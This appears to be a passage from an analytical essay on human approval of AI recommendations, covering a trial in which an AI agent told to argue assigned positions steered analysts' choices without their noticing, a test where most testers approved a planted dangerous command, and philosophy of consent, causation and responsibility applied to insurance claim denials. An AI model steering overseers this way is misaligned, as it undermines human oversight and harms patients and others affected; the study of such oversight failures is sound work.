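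The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. The estimated effect of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By then the analysts had their estimates, and the board's threshold left them less to decide.

The agent may already have influenced the result through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An approver who concentrates on the last step, as the claims reviewer does when pressing "confirm", could therefore miss most of the influence.

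### Reasons given afterwards

Herdağdelen and colleagues then asked the analysts to justify their choices. Most analysts correctly remembered what they had decided, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. 新智元 reports that analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident as the rest (71 out of 100 versus 73).

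The questions asked why an analyst had chosen one option over the other, and "because a hectare is easier to compare across farms" would be an honest answer whoever had thought of it first. People don't always credit colleagues for the good arguments they adopt, so the 15% doesn't measure how many analysts were willing to admit an influence. The finding is still a problem for anyone who relies on written reasons to check whether a professional thought independently, because a coin flip may have determined which option those reasons supported.

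People also misjudge what influences them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices shown to estate agents and students. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the property and its neighbourhood.

### How far the trial reaches

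IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. A sample of fifty people is large enough to detect an effect of 72 points, but it could easily miss a moderate protective effect.

The task was fictional and the data were synthetic. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and that nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. People might defend their views harder in a field they know, with their own reputation at stake. The team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which matters little for a result as large as the 86% but is another reason to be cautious about the borderline results.

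The agent was also instructed to take a side, which could make it more one-sided than an ordinary assistant. But ordinary assistants also lean toward certain options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned positions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. A thousand analysts using that agent might all get arguments for the same method, with no random assignment to reveal the effect.

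Analysts who found the agent's code reliable also had some reason to trust its opinions. Six of the eleven other analysts who chose to work without AI made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it. This comparison is rough because the eleven chose their own group, and the agent's skill at avoiding errors is little evidence of which of two defensible methods to prefer.

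### Persuaded, or just going along

The first explanation, good advice, cannot account for either result. The planted command was dangerous, and the coin flips determined what was recommended regardless of its merits. Good advice may still play a part in everyday approvals, where most commands are probably harmless.

Fading attention is a better explanation for the testers than for the analysts. The analysts had only a handful of decisions to make in about an hour, and they later remembered most of them accurately. They often changed their stated views when the agent disagreed with them and rarely did when it agreed, which also suggests that they had taken in what it recommended.

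Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded by the agent's arguments or just went along. KIberblick reports that on 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. If an agent carries on with its preferred method when nobody objects, that method is close to a passive default, even though the agent presented it as advice. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the agent's arguments from the ease of letting it continue. Repeating the arguments afterwards is consistent with either explanation, since someone who went along to save time would still need a justification for the questionnaire.

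Convincing advice does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had some participants discuss a real donation decision with an AI chatbot or another person, and gave others no advice. Those who received advice judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donation decisions did not differ between the groups. People deciding what to give may have firmer views than analysts choosing a statistical method for an unfamiliar cooperative. An AI's influence on an approver may therefore depend on whether the approver already cares about the answer.

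## What an accepted default shows about the person's will

When a possible organ donor dies, nobody can ask what they wanted. Relatives and doctors have to work it out from a register, which may list people who never made a choice. An insurer has a similar problem when it uses an approval log to work out whether a reviewer thought a denial was right.

### Guessing a donor's "true wish"

In *Underlying Wishes and Nudged Choices* (2018), the psychologists Yiling Lin, Magda Osman, Adam Harris and Daniel Read asked people to guess what a dead person had wanted, as relatives do. Participants in the three experiments came from America and from European countries with opt-in or opt-out laws. They read about a fictional person who had died as a registered donor and judged how likely it was that this person's "true wish" was to donate. The researchers randomly varied whether the person had been registered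 under a system of opt-in, opt-out, mandated choice or compulsory registration.

Queen Mary University of London's *Opt-out organ donation register unlikely to increase number of donations* reports that participants judged a person's wish to donate organs to be stronger under opt-in and mandated choice than under opt-out and compulsory registration. The pattern held whichever country the participants came from. Osman's explanation is that a free choice indicates a preference, while someone registered without choosing may or may not have wanted to be.

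Lin's thesis, *A Critical Examination of Nudge on Theoretical and Ethical Grounds*, reports the same pattern for pensions. People thought enrolment by default was less likely than an active choice to match the saver's true preference, so the inference extends beyond decisions about death and the body.

The default may also change what a person thinks they are agreeing to. Shai Davidai, Thomas Gilovich and Lee Ross reported in 2012 that people saw agreeing to donate as a more substantial act under an opt-in policy than under an opt-out one. Two registered donors may therefore both be willing, although one sees donating as a serious gift and the other as what everybody does. The study did not test this, but a reviewer might likewise feel that ticking an empty "deny" box refuses a patient something, while confirming a ticked one just processes a claim.

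### The inference in numbers

These experiments show how people interpret a registration, but not whether their interpretation is right. An invented example shows why it could be. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 people want to donate and 400 do not. Under opt-in, half of the willing register, along with 2% of the unwilling, perhaps by mistake. Under opt-out, 99% of the willing stay on the register, but so do 85% of the unwilling, who never get around to removing themselves. Under mandated choice, 95% of the willing and 5% of the unwilling answer "yes".

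| System (invented figures) | Willing people registered | Unwilling people registered | Chance that a registered person is willing | Chance that an unregistered person is willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 300 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Opt-out | 594 | 340 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Mandated choice | 570 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The fourth column is the share of people on the register who are willing. It is 0.97 under opt-in (300 of 308) and 0.64 under opt-out (594 of 934). The opt-out figure is only slightly higher than the 0.60 expected without checking the register.

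Registration is evidence of willingness to the extent that willing people are more likely to register than unwilling people. Under opt-in, willing people are 25 times as likely to register (50% against 2%), but under opt-out they are only 1.16 times as likely (99% against 85%). In both systems, leaving the default is strong evidence of what a person wants, while staying with it is weak evidence. Someone who opts out almost certainly objects, but someone who does not opt in may well be willing. Both answers are informative only under mandated choice.

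Real registers fit parts of this pattern. In *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, Kessler and Roth (2025) gave 1,043 Massachusetts residents the chance to change their actual donor status. Massachusetts has an opt-in register, and 666 participants were already on it. Only six left. Of the 666, 355 had to answer a yes/no question, so inertia alone could not keep them registered, and 353 of them still chose to stay. Of the 377 participants who were not registered, 27% joined when asked, although all had earlier passed up the chance. Kessler and Roth acknowledge that some may have joined because they thought the researchers would approve.

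In a separate survey, Kessler and Roth asked 803 people whether relatives should donate the organs of someone who was not registered. When the person had left an opt-in box unticked, 38% said yes, compared with 27% when the person had selected "I do not want to register". *Assessing the factors that influence the donation of a deceased family member's organs* (Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson, 2023) reports a similar distinction under the opt-out law in Wales. Its 848 participants were less willing to approve donation for a relative who had opted out than for one who had recorded nothing.

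Families in the UK make this judgment when staff approach them about organ donation. People there can record a decision to donate or to refuse, and the law presumes consent from most adults who record neither. In 2024–25, families agreed to donation in 87% of cases where the patient had opted in (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Potential Donor Audit*), but in only 48.2% of cases where the law presumed consent (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Annual opt out summary report 2024/25*). The following year, families declined in 602 presumed-consent cases, 55% of those in which staff approached them (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026).

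Weak evidence cannot explain the whole gap, since families have their own objections and the families of registered donors may be more favourable to donation anyway. But silence is probably weaker evidence in the UK than in the hypothetical opt-out system, because almost 29 million people have already registered as donors, which removes many of the willing people from the group that said nothing.

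### People who had no wish to begin with

The table divides everybody into willing and unwilling, but some people are undecided. In a 2009 survey of the European Union, 55% of people said they would donate, 27% said they would not and 18% were unsure. Beraldo and Karpus (2021) cite these figures in *Nudging to donate organs* and argue that a default can match what people "truly want" only if they have a reasonably stable preference that takes in everything they care about, such as both saving lives and following a religious rule. They must also have had that preference before the default, because otherwise the default may have produced the preference it seems to satisfy.

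Whether the conditions hold depends on why people keep the default. Someone who always meant to register but kept putting it off has a prior preference, and an opt-out law can carry it out. Beraldo and Karpus think the same may be true of some people moved by loss aversion, but not of people who keep the default because they take it as a recommendation from experts.

That last conclusion needs adjusting for someone who approves an AI's recommendations. A donor is deciding about their own body, so it matters whether the wish was already theirs. A reviewer has to judge whether a scan is necessary, and it is fine to reach that judgment because the AI pointed to a test result in the file. The reviewer then has a reason and could give it to the patient. But the approval alone doesn't show that this happened, and the coin-flip trial with the 50 analysts suggests that a fluent explanation afterwards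 doesn't show it either.

### An approver who approves nearly everything

The same arithmetic applies to an approval log. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI proposes 100 denials and that a reviewer who studied every file would agree with 90 of them. A careful reviewer approves 98% of those 90 and 20% of the other ten. When this reviewer approves a denial, the chance that they would agree with it after full study rises from 0.90 to 0.98.

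A hurried reviewer approves 99% of the AI proposals they would agree with on full study, and 99% of those they would not. They would agree with 90% of all the proposals, so the chance that they would agree with one they approved is also 90%. That figure comes entirely from the quality of the AI's proposals, and the approval is no further evidence that the reviewer would agree.

In a test, 86.4% of the testers approved a dangerous command that Anthropic had planted. Even if all the testers had approved every harmless command, they would have been only 1.16 times as likely to approve a harmless command as the dangerous one. This rough real-world ratio happens to match the one in the invented opt-out register. It is an average, though, and some testers may have read every prompt. Their approvals would mean more, but someone who has only the pooled log can't identify them.

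A click can still be meaningful in some settings. Kessler and Roth worried that people might tick an opt-in box out of habit, so they asked some participants to indicate whether they were 100 years old. None of the 308 people who saw this as an opt-in box was that old, and only two ticked it. People seem to pay attention to a single unusual question, but an approver may not pay the same attention to the fiftieth similar prompt.

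### Requiring an answer

The case for mandated choice, which looks like the obvious remedy, rests on how clear the answers are, not on how many people say yes. Its advocates in organ donation also hoped it would produce more donors, as it had in Johnson and Goldstein's hypothetical experiment, but Kessler and Roth found no such gain in real registrations. Among unregistered participants, those who had to answer yes or no joined at a rate 2 to 4 percentage points lower than those who saw an opt-in box, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Changes to the wording of official forms in California, New York and Hawaii had an overall effect close to zero.

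Mandated choice also forces people to answer. In *Nudging in Donation Policies*, MacKay and Saylor describe a dispute about whether that is better or worse than a default. MacKay and the philosopher Alexandra Robinson object that a default bypasses people's reasoning. Mandated choice is coercive, for example if people can't get a driving licence without answering, but MacKay thinks the freedom not to state a preference is worth very little. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies that defaults can support autonomy by letting people save their limited attention for what matters most to them. Even so, he accepts that a default is wrong where an explicit statement of someone's wishes is needed.

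A claims reviewer can hardly complain about having to answer, because answering is the job, though Sunstein's point about attention still has some force when there are 120 claims a day. Showing the recommendation without preselecting it would establish less than a plain yes/no question does for donors. It would show that the reviewer meant to submit "deny", but if the reviewer copied the system's advice into the empty box, the answer would show as little about their own judgment as a confirmed default does.

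### When silence counts as consent

A passive default requires no answer, so its defenders must explain how silence can amount to consent. MacKay and Saylor list three explanations that philosophers have offered for opt-out donation. Presumed consent holds that the person would have agreed if asked. This is a guess about their wishes, and in the invented register it had a 0.64 chance of being right. Normative consent holds that the person ought to agree, which makes their actual wishes largely irrelevant. Implicit consent holds that failing to object is itself a way of consenting.

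In 1689, John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* that people can consent without saying so. He held that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even just by travelling on the highway, tacitly consents to obey its laws. David Hume answered that a man carried onto a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board when the alternative is to leap into the ocean.

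In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons describes when silence counts as consent. In his example, the chairman of a board announces that the next meeting will move to another day and asks for objections. If nobody objects, the directors have all consented, provided that they know the chairman is asking for their consent and how long they have to object, and that objecting is reasonably easy and would not seriously harm them. Locke's traveller does not meet several of these conditions. Whether the midnight list of pending denials meets each one depends on how the insurer runs it.

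Opt-out donation is weakest on awareness. Bangor University's *Opt-out laws designed to make organ donation easier* (2024) finds that many people still do not understand that the law presumes their consent if they don't opt out. One prospective donor quoted in *If I donate my organs it's a gift* said, "Providing no objection is not actually consenting". A professional reviewer is more likely to know the rule, but must also know that this particular claim is on the list, and a reviewer who is off sick does not.

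A midnight deadline is clear, but it must also leave the reviewer enough time. If the insurer adds 120 claims at six in the evening, the reviewer has three minutes for each, with no break. Objecting is easy if there is a "stop" button beside every claim, but not if the reviewer has to write a justification and get a supervisor's signature.

For Simmons, silence does not count as consent if objecting would have severe consequences, such as losing one's job. Silence might still count as consent if the penalty is smaller, such as a lower productivity score. But it would be weaker evidence that the reviewer agrees, because a reviewer who disagrees would have another reason to keep quiet.

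Even when the list meets all four conditions, silence shows less about the reviewer's judgment than it seems to. Consent can commit people to things they never wanted. A director who privately preferred the old meeting day but didn't object has still consented to the new one, and can't later complain that nobody asked. Consent also normally concerns the consenting person's own rights, such as those over a director's time or a donor's body, but the claim belongs to the patient, who hasn't consented to anything. The reviewer's silence means at most that the denial went out with the reviewer's authority.

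### The pre-ticked box in court

European law has taken a stricter view of active defaults. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry form had a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies, small files that let companies track what people do on the web. A consumer federation sued. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that users do not give valid consent through a box they must untick to refuse.

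Much of the court's reasoning concerned evidence. When a user leaves a tick in place, nobody can objectively establish whether they agreed, because they may not have read the accompanying text or even noticed the box. The court held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not enough to show consent to the cookies.

The claims reviewer's confirm button is different because pressing it only submits the denial, so the reviewer can hardly claim to have been trying to do something unrelated. The ruling also concerns people's control over their own devices and data, and does not govern how insurance staff approve claims. But its point about evidence still applies, because a tick that the software placed and the reviewer left alone can't show that the reviewer considered the alternative.

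### Careless people are responsible too

Someone might object that none of this matters for responsibility. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is to blame despite not wanting to hit anyone. If people are responsible for what they do carelessly, then a reviewer who confirms a wrongful denial is responsible whether or not the click expressed a judgment.

The objection is right that responsibility doesn't require a wish for the outcome, but the reason for holding the reviewer responsible depends on whether they endorsed the denial. If they did, the patient can blame them for the judgment itself. If they never opened the file, the patient can blame them for failing to look, which is culpable ignorance. The reviewer may also be answerable because deciding the claim was their job. Weak evidence of the reviewer's will removes only the basis for the first complaint, since the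 other two grounds depend on facts about the reviewer's work.

Accepting a default is weak evidence of a person's will, but it doesn't show that the will was absent. A reviewer who studied the file and agreed with the AI's reasoning is fully responsible for that judgment, even though the log can't show that they did so. But the insurer can't rely on the log to assure the patient that a doctor considered the case and agreed.

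## Whether the approver causes the outcome

A reviewer can cause a denial without agreeing with it. An approval log is poor evidence of what the reviewer thought, but the patient might still say that the reviewer caused the denial. Whether the patient is right depends on which screen the insurer used and on what counts as a cause.

### The counterfactual test

A common test for causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. Philosophers call this test counterfactual because it concerns something that did not happen. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) trace the test to a remark David Hume made in 1748.

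In the open choice, the reviewer ticks "deny" and submits the form. If the reviewer hadn't done this, the claim would have waited and the insurer would have sent no letter, so the reviewer's decision passes the test. It also passes in the unselected recommendation and in the active default, where the tick does nothing until the reviewer confirms it. On this test, confirming a pre-ticked denial causes the denial just as much as ticking an empty box does.

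Under the passive default, by contrast, the letter would still have gone out at midnight if the reviewer had been away all day. Nothing the reviewer did was necessary for it to go out, so they could have contributed only by omission, by failing to stop it.

Halpern and Hitchcock express such relationships as equations, in which a variable is 1 if something happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let D be the denial, P the AI's proposal, C the reviewer confirming it, and S the reviewer stopping the letter. The active default is then D = P × C, and the passive default is D = P × (1 − S). In both equations the reviewer could have changed D from 1 to 0, but only the active default requires the reviewer to act for the denial to happen (C = 1). Under the passive default, the AI's proposal leads to a denial as long as the reviewer doesn't stop the letter (S = 0).

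The AI's proposal passes the test too, because D is 0 in both equations when P is 0. An outcome can have many causes, so the reviewer's click doesn't rule out the AI or the insurer. People may still see the human as the main cause. In a scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI instructed a person to make money, and the person decided to do it by hacking banks. Participants gave the person an average causal rating of 92 and the AI 25. But that person chose the method and carried out the crime, which is much more than a reviewer does by pressing "confirm".

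Whether the active default matches the open choice also depends on which outcome is in question. The click is necessary for the denial letter, but a patient who needs the scan this week also goes without it while the claim waits, and only a decision to pay would prevent that.

A reviewer might object that confirming only let the denial through. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, describes a man who signs a "do not resuscitate" form after his wife's heart attack. The doctor was on his way to restart her heart, but because of the form he doesn't, and she dies. McGrath thinks the husband allowed her to die rather than making her die, even though signing is an act. A confirm button might similarly release a denial that the software has already prepared. But McGrath still counts the signature as a cause of the death, so the click may still be a cause of the denial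 even if it only let the denial through.

### When failing to act is a cause

The passive default raises an older dispute about whether omissions can be causes. In McGrath's main example, Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Most people would say his failure caused its death. But the plant would also have survived if Carlos, a stranger in Australia, had watered it, and the same is true of everybody else. If passing the counterfactual test is enough to make an omission a cause, billions of people caused the plant's death. Likewise, every employee who could have stopped the midnight letter would be a cause of the denial.

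Halpern and Hitchcock set out four positions on whether omissions are causes. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore say they never are. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer accept them as genuine causes, while Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status. McGrath says it depends on what the person was supposed to do.

Lewis accepts that there are far more causes than people mention, and says people leave most of them out because mentioning them would be irrelevant. McGrath replies that people do more than leave Carlos out. If asked, they would sincerely deny that he caused the plant's death. Beebee suggests that people confuse causing an event with helping to explain it. But McGrath argues that Carlos's failure explains the death in the same way that Barry's does, since we learn from each that a possible rescue did not happen. The confusion would therefore lead people to name Carlos as a cause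 too.

After considering several ways to single out Barry, McGrath proposes that an omission causes an outcome if and only if both occur and the missing event is a "normal would-be preventer" of the outcome. Such an event would have prevented the outcome and, by some standard in force, was supposed to. Promises can set these standards, as can the functions of machines and people's regular habits. The cause doesn't have to be the failure of the person most likely to water the plant. Larry, who promises to water plants because he enjoys seeing them die, was never likely to do it, yet his failure would be a cause. A moral duty isn't necessary either, because an alarm clock that fails to ring can make someone late.

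*Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) tested whether ordinary judgments fit the proposal McGrath published in 2005. Participants read that Janet and Kate had both failed to oil a machine, which then broke down. When only Janet was expected to oil it, 21% agreed that Kate's failure caused the breakdown. When Kate was the assigned backup, 92% agreed, though nothing about the machine or the oil had changed. Nearly everyone named Janet as a cause in both versions. The results include only 65 people's answers, but the difference is very large.

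In the passive default, the reviewer's failure to stop a wrongful denial is also a cause of it, because the insurer gave this reviewer the list and the duty to stop wrongful denials. A colleague who could have opened the list but had no duty to is in Carlos's position. If the reviewer is off sick and nobody takes over, the relevant failure may be the manager's. Similarly, McGrath says that if Alice goes on holiday without arranging for anyone to water her plant, her failure is a cause of its death, but the failure of the reliable neighbour she forgot to ask is not.

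Oddly, this approach implies that a reviewer who lets a correct denial through would not normally count as causing it, because the reviewer has no duty to stop it. But under an active default, the reviewer's click causes both correct and wrongful denials.

Engineers have begun to build the idea into software. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for tracing harm caused by groups of AI agents, uses assigned duties to determine when an absence counts as a cause. But someone who assigns a duty can still be part of the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a neighbour who agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. They suspect people would hold the neighbour just as culpable but would see the homeowner as part of the cause, for choosing that neighbour. An insurer that gives the midnight list to someone it knows never reads it is in a similar position to the homeowner.

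*Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (Stark, 2025) describes the legal scholar Andrew Simester's view that an omission can cause an outcome, but one person's failure to prevent an outcome can't relieve another of causal responsibility for it. On this view, the insurer that set the midnight rule could not treat the denial as the reviewer's alone. Stark thinks Simester needs to explain more fully why the law should treat omissions as causes rather than as a separate ground of responsibility.

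One objection to McGrath's proposal is that many philosophers regard causation as a natural relation, like gravity, and it seems strange that a promise could affect it. *Absence and Abnormality* also offers counterexamples involving double prevention, in which one thing stops another from preventing an outcome. This dispute matters less for the claims reviewer, because someone who denies that omissions are causes can still blame the reviewer for neglecting a duty that others who did nothing didn't have.

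### The other meaning of "default"

Philosophers of causation use "default" in a different sense. Halpern and Hitchcock define it as an assumption about what happens when no further information is available, such as that a bird can fly. They connect it with what is normal, which can mean what usually happens or what a rule requires.

People tend to name a departure from the normal as the cause. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, but people say the match caused it. If the fire broke out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, they might well say the oxygen caused it.

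The best-known experiment concerns a philosophy department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors may not. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. If either of them had not taken a pen, the receptionist would have had one. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to +3, and the average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) think it is useful to single out one cause in this way, because it directs attention to what people should change. It makes more sense to get the professor to follow the rule than to stop the assistant from taking a pen.

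Suppose that reviewers confirm nearly every denial the AI proposes. One reviewer overrides a denial and pays for a scan, and the patient has a severe reaction to the dye. Another confirms the denial of a scan, and a tumour goes unnoticed. Colleagues will readily name the override as the cause of the reaction because it was unusual. They may treat the confirmation as a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire, even though paying would have led to the scan.

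Halpern and Hitchcock's theory predicts this difference. To judge whether something is a cause, they compare what happened with an alternative in which it is absent and the outcome doesn't occur. The more normal that alternative is, the stronger the candidate cause. When an approver refuses, the alternative is confirming, which is more normal, so the refusal ranks high as a cause. When an approver confirms, the alternative is refusing, which is less normal, so the confirmation may not count as a cause at all.

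That prediction assumes that "normal" means "usual". But professors in the pen story usually took pens too, and people still judged Professor Smith to be the cause because a rule forbade it. If the insurer requires its reviewers to read every file, people could likewise see confirming an unread denial as the cause, even if every reviewer does it. Researchers disagree about how people weigh frequency against rules, and the pen experiment did not involve AI approvals.

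The law's treatment of later actors also fits this pattern. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock analyse, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he acted maliciously. By analogy, an insurer's faulty AI would remain a cause of a denial that a reviewer carelessly confirmed, but might not if the reviewer knowingly denied a valid claim out of spite. American employment law has a "cat's paw" rule for tainted recommendations.

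The two meanings of "default" are easy to confuse in an argument such as "denial was the default, so the reviewer didn't really do anything". On the approval screen, the default is a setting that the insurer chose. In the theory of causation, it is what normally happens or ought to happen. An insurer could change the pre-ticked box from "pay" to "deny", but this would not make it normal to refuse patients the scans they need. A lawyer who relies on a particular default to argue about who caused a harm must defend that choice, as Halpern and Hitchcock point out, and the fact that a box was pre-ticked is not a sufficient defence.

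Judgments about "the" cause may also include blame. *Causation and norms of proper functioning* describes a debate over whether people sometimes use "cause" to mean "is morally responsible for". If they do, using their causal judgments to prove that the reviewer is responsible would be circular. The equations avoid this problem because D = P × C holds whether or not anyone would call the click the cause.

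### When a colleague would have approved anyway

A reviewer might say, "If I hadn't confirmed it, my colleague would have." This is often believable, since only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a plainly dangerous command. On the simple counterfactual test, the reviewer's click would then not be a cause of the denial, which would have gone out anyway.

In a well-known philosophical example of this problem, Assassin poisons Victim's drink while Backup stands ready to do it if Assassin doesn't. Victim would have died either way, but Assassin is clearly a cause of the death and Backup is not. Halpern and Hitchcock get this result by holding fixed that Backup did not act, so Victim would have lived if Assassin had done nothing. The willing colleague did not act either, and if we hold that fixed, the denial depends on the reviewer's click.

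The legal test that *AUDITA* uses leads to the same answer. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The AI's proposal and the reviewer's click together were sufficient for the denial, but the proposal alone was not. The colleague's willingness was not part of that set.

Redundant omissions are harder cases for the counterfactual test. Suppose two reviewers share the midnight list and neither stops a letter. If either could have stopped it alone, both failures pass the test. But if the insurer requires both to press "stop", neither failure passes, because neither reviewer could have stopped the letter alone.

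*How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio 2004) describes two workers at a chemical plant who must press separate buttons at the same moment to prevent an explosion. Each decides to keep reading a magazine instead. Sartorio argues that neither worker's failure caused the explosion, since pressing only one button would not have prevented it. Both workers are still responsible, because otherwise each one's wrongdoing would excuse the other. Their joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and each is responsible for that failure. If one button had instead been jammed, with nobody in the room with it, the worker at the other button would be responsible only for not trying.

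The claim that neither failure was a cause is the most disputable step. The test in *AUDITA* seems to count both as causes, because one unpressed button was enough to let the explosion happen. Sartorio answers that counting them would make almost any omission a cause of whatever followed. On either view, neither reviewer can excuse their own failure by pointing to the other's.

### When the system keeps asking

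When a reviewer refuses to confirm a denial, a system could also send it to other reviewers, one at a time, until somebody confirms it. If reviewers refused bad proposals independently and as rarely as the testers did, the first two would both refuse less than 2% of the time. The reviewer who confirms the denial might say that it was inevitable.

Excuses such as "I had no choice" seem to rest on the idea that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) calls the principle of alternative possibilities. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt argues that this principle is false. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform an action and watches him make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against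 it, Black will force him, perhaps by threatening him, hypnotizing him or directly manipulating his brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do it, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black, who had no influence on what he did. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place.

The system that keeps asking has less power than Black. It makes the denial nearly inevitable, but it doesn't force this reviewer to confirm it. Frankfurt thinks Jones has no excuse, and the reviewer has a weaker case for one because they could have refused and left the decision to someone else.

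Frankfurt's argument remains controversial. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out one reply, that Jones did have a small alternative because he could have avoided giving the sign that would trigger Black's intervention. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that people persuaded by the story have been "taken in by a bad argument". Even if these critics are right that responsibility requires an alternative, the reviewer had one and so meets that requirement.

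The excuse is stronger if the system returns the denial to the same reviewer each time. Frankfurt would replace the old principle with a narrower one, under which people are not responsible for an action they did only because they could not have done otherwise. A reviewer who refuses five times and gives in on the sixth because the software won't open the next claim may nearly fit that description. A reviewer who reads the file and agrees with the denial at once does not, even if the software would have kept returning it after each refusal.

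Frankfurt's example concerns an action, and inevitability may matter more for omissions. Sartorio imagines someone on a beach who decides not to rescue a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have made the rescue impossible. Sartorio thinks this person is responsible for not trying, but not for the child's death. Suppose a reviewer ignores the midnight list, and the software would have restored any denial the reviewer stopped. On Sartorio's reasoning, the reviewer is responsible for failing to try but not for the denial. A reviewer who confirms an equally inevitable denial does not have this defence, because that reviewer's click sent the letter.

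## Whether approving is morally different from choosing

A reviewer who confirms a pre-ticked denial causes it, and so does a reviewer who ticks "deny" on an empty form. If the patient needed the scan, it is a further question whether both reviewers are equally to blame. The case for saying that they are, the equivalence argument, has four premises:

1. The approver could have refused, just as the chooser could have picked the other option.
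2. The approver knew, or should have known, what the recommendation proposed.
3. The approver foresaw the same outcome as a chooser would have foreseen.
4. Nothing else affects how responsible a person is.

If all four are true, the approver and the chooser are equally responsible for the consequences. This conclusion is attractive because it would be strange if an insurer could make its staff less blameworthy by adding a tick to a form.

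The argument works best for a reviewer who has read the file. That reviewer could have paid for the scan, knew that the click would refuse it, and foresaw that the patient would go without it. A reviewer who never opened the file meets the knowledge premise only because it includes the words "should have known", and foresaw little. Even for the careful reviewer, the argument depends on the claim that nothing else matters, which many philosophers reject.

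### Doing harm and allowing it

According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, it is harder to justify doing harm than merely allowing it. Woollard defends the doctrine in *If This Is My Body* with the example of Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital at once. In the first version, a boulder blocks his road, and he can clear it in time only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped below. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car, but would then reach the hospital too late. Intuitively, Bob may drive on in the second version but may not push the boulder in the first, although the stakes for both men are the same.

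Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, traced such judgments to two kinds of duty. Negative duties forbid us to injure people, positive duties require us to help them, and the negative ones are generally stronger. She thought that there was something wrong with people who let others starve in distant countries, but that equating this with sending them poisoned food would be nonsense. She also described two ways of allowing something to happen. A person can choose not to prevent it, as in leaving a tap leaking, or enable it by removing an obstacle, as in pulling out a plug.

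Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, instead based the distinction on action and inaction. Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, drew a similar distinction, using the example of a vehicle rolling towards a cliff. If John kicks away a rock that would have stopped it, the vehicle falls because of something he did, whereas if he fails to put a rock in its path, it falls because of something he did not do.

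Confirming a denial on an active default resembles kicking away the rock, so Quinn and Bennett would both count it as doing. Foot's idea of enabling better supports a reviewer who says that confirming only let the denial through.

But the same defence would also apply to many shootings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cites Jonathan Schaffer's observation that in many guns the trigger works by removing a barrier, and nobody thinks that someone who shoots a person merely allows the death. Jeff McMahan's account also counts against the reviewer. He holds that someone who removes a barrier merely allows the harm only if they provided the barrier themselves, and the barrier either needs their continued effort or is not yet working. Here the barrier is the rule that claims wait for confirmation. The reviewer did not create that rule, which already works and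 takes no effort to maintain.

Foot set aside one kind of allowing, giving permission, because it involves authority. An approver gives this kind of permission, so saying that the reviewer "allowed" the denial doesn't show that they merely stood by while it happened.

### Letting the deadline pass

A reviewer who ignores the midnight list seems only to refrain from preventing the denials, which would make a passive default a case of allowing harm. But Quinn counted some people who let a machine keep running as doing harm. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard describes his example of a passenger on a train on its way to rescue five people. The passenger sees someone on the track and could stop the train, but lets it run on for the sake of the five. Quinn thought that this passenger does harm through the train, because they control it and want it to continue, and he called this "a kind of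 complicity". By the same test, a reviewer who ignores the list because they want the denials to go out does harm through the software, while one who forgot the list only allows harm.

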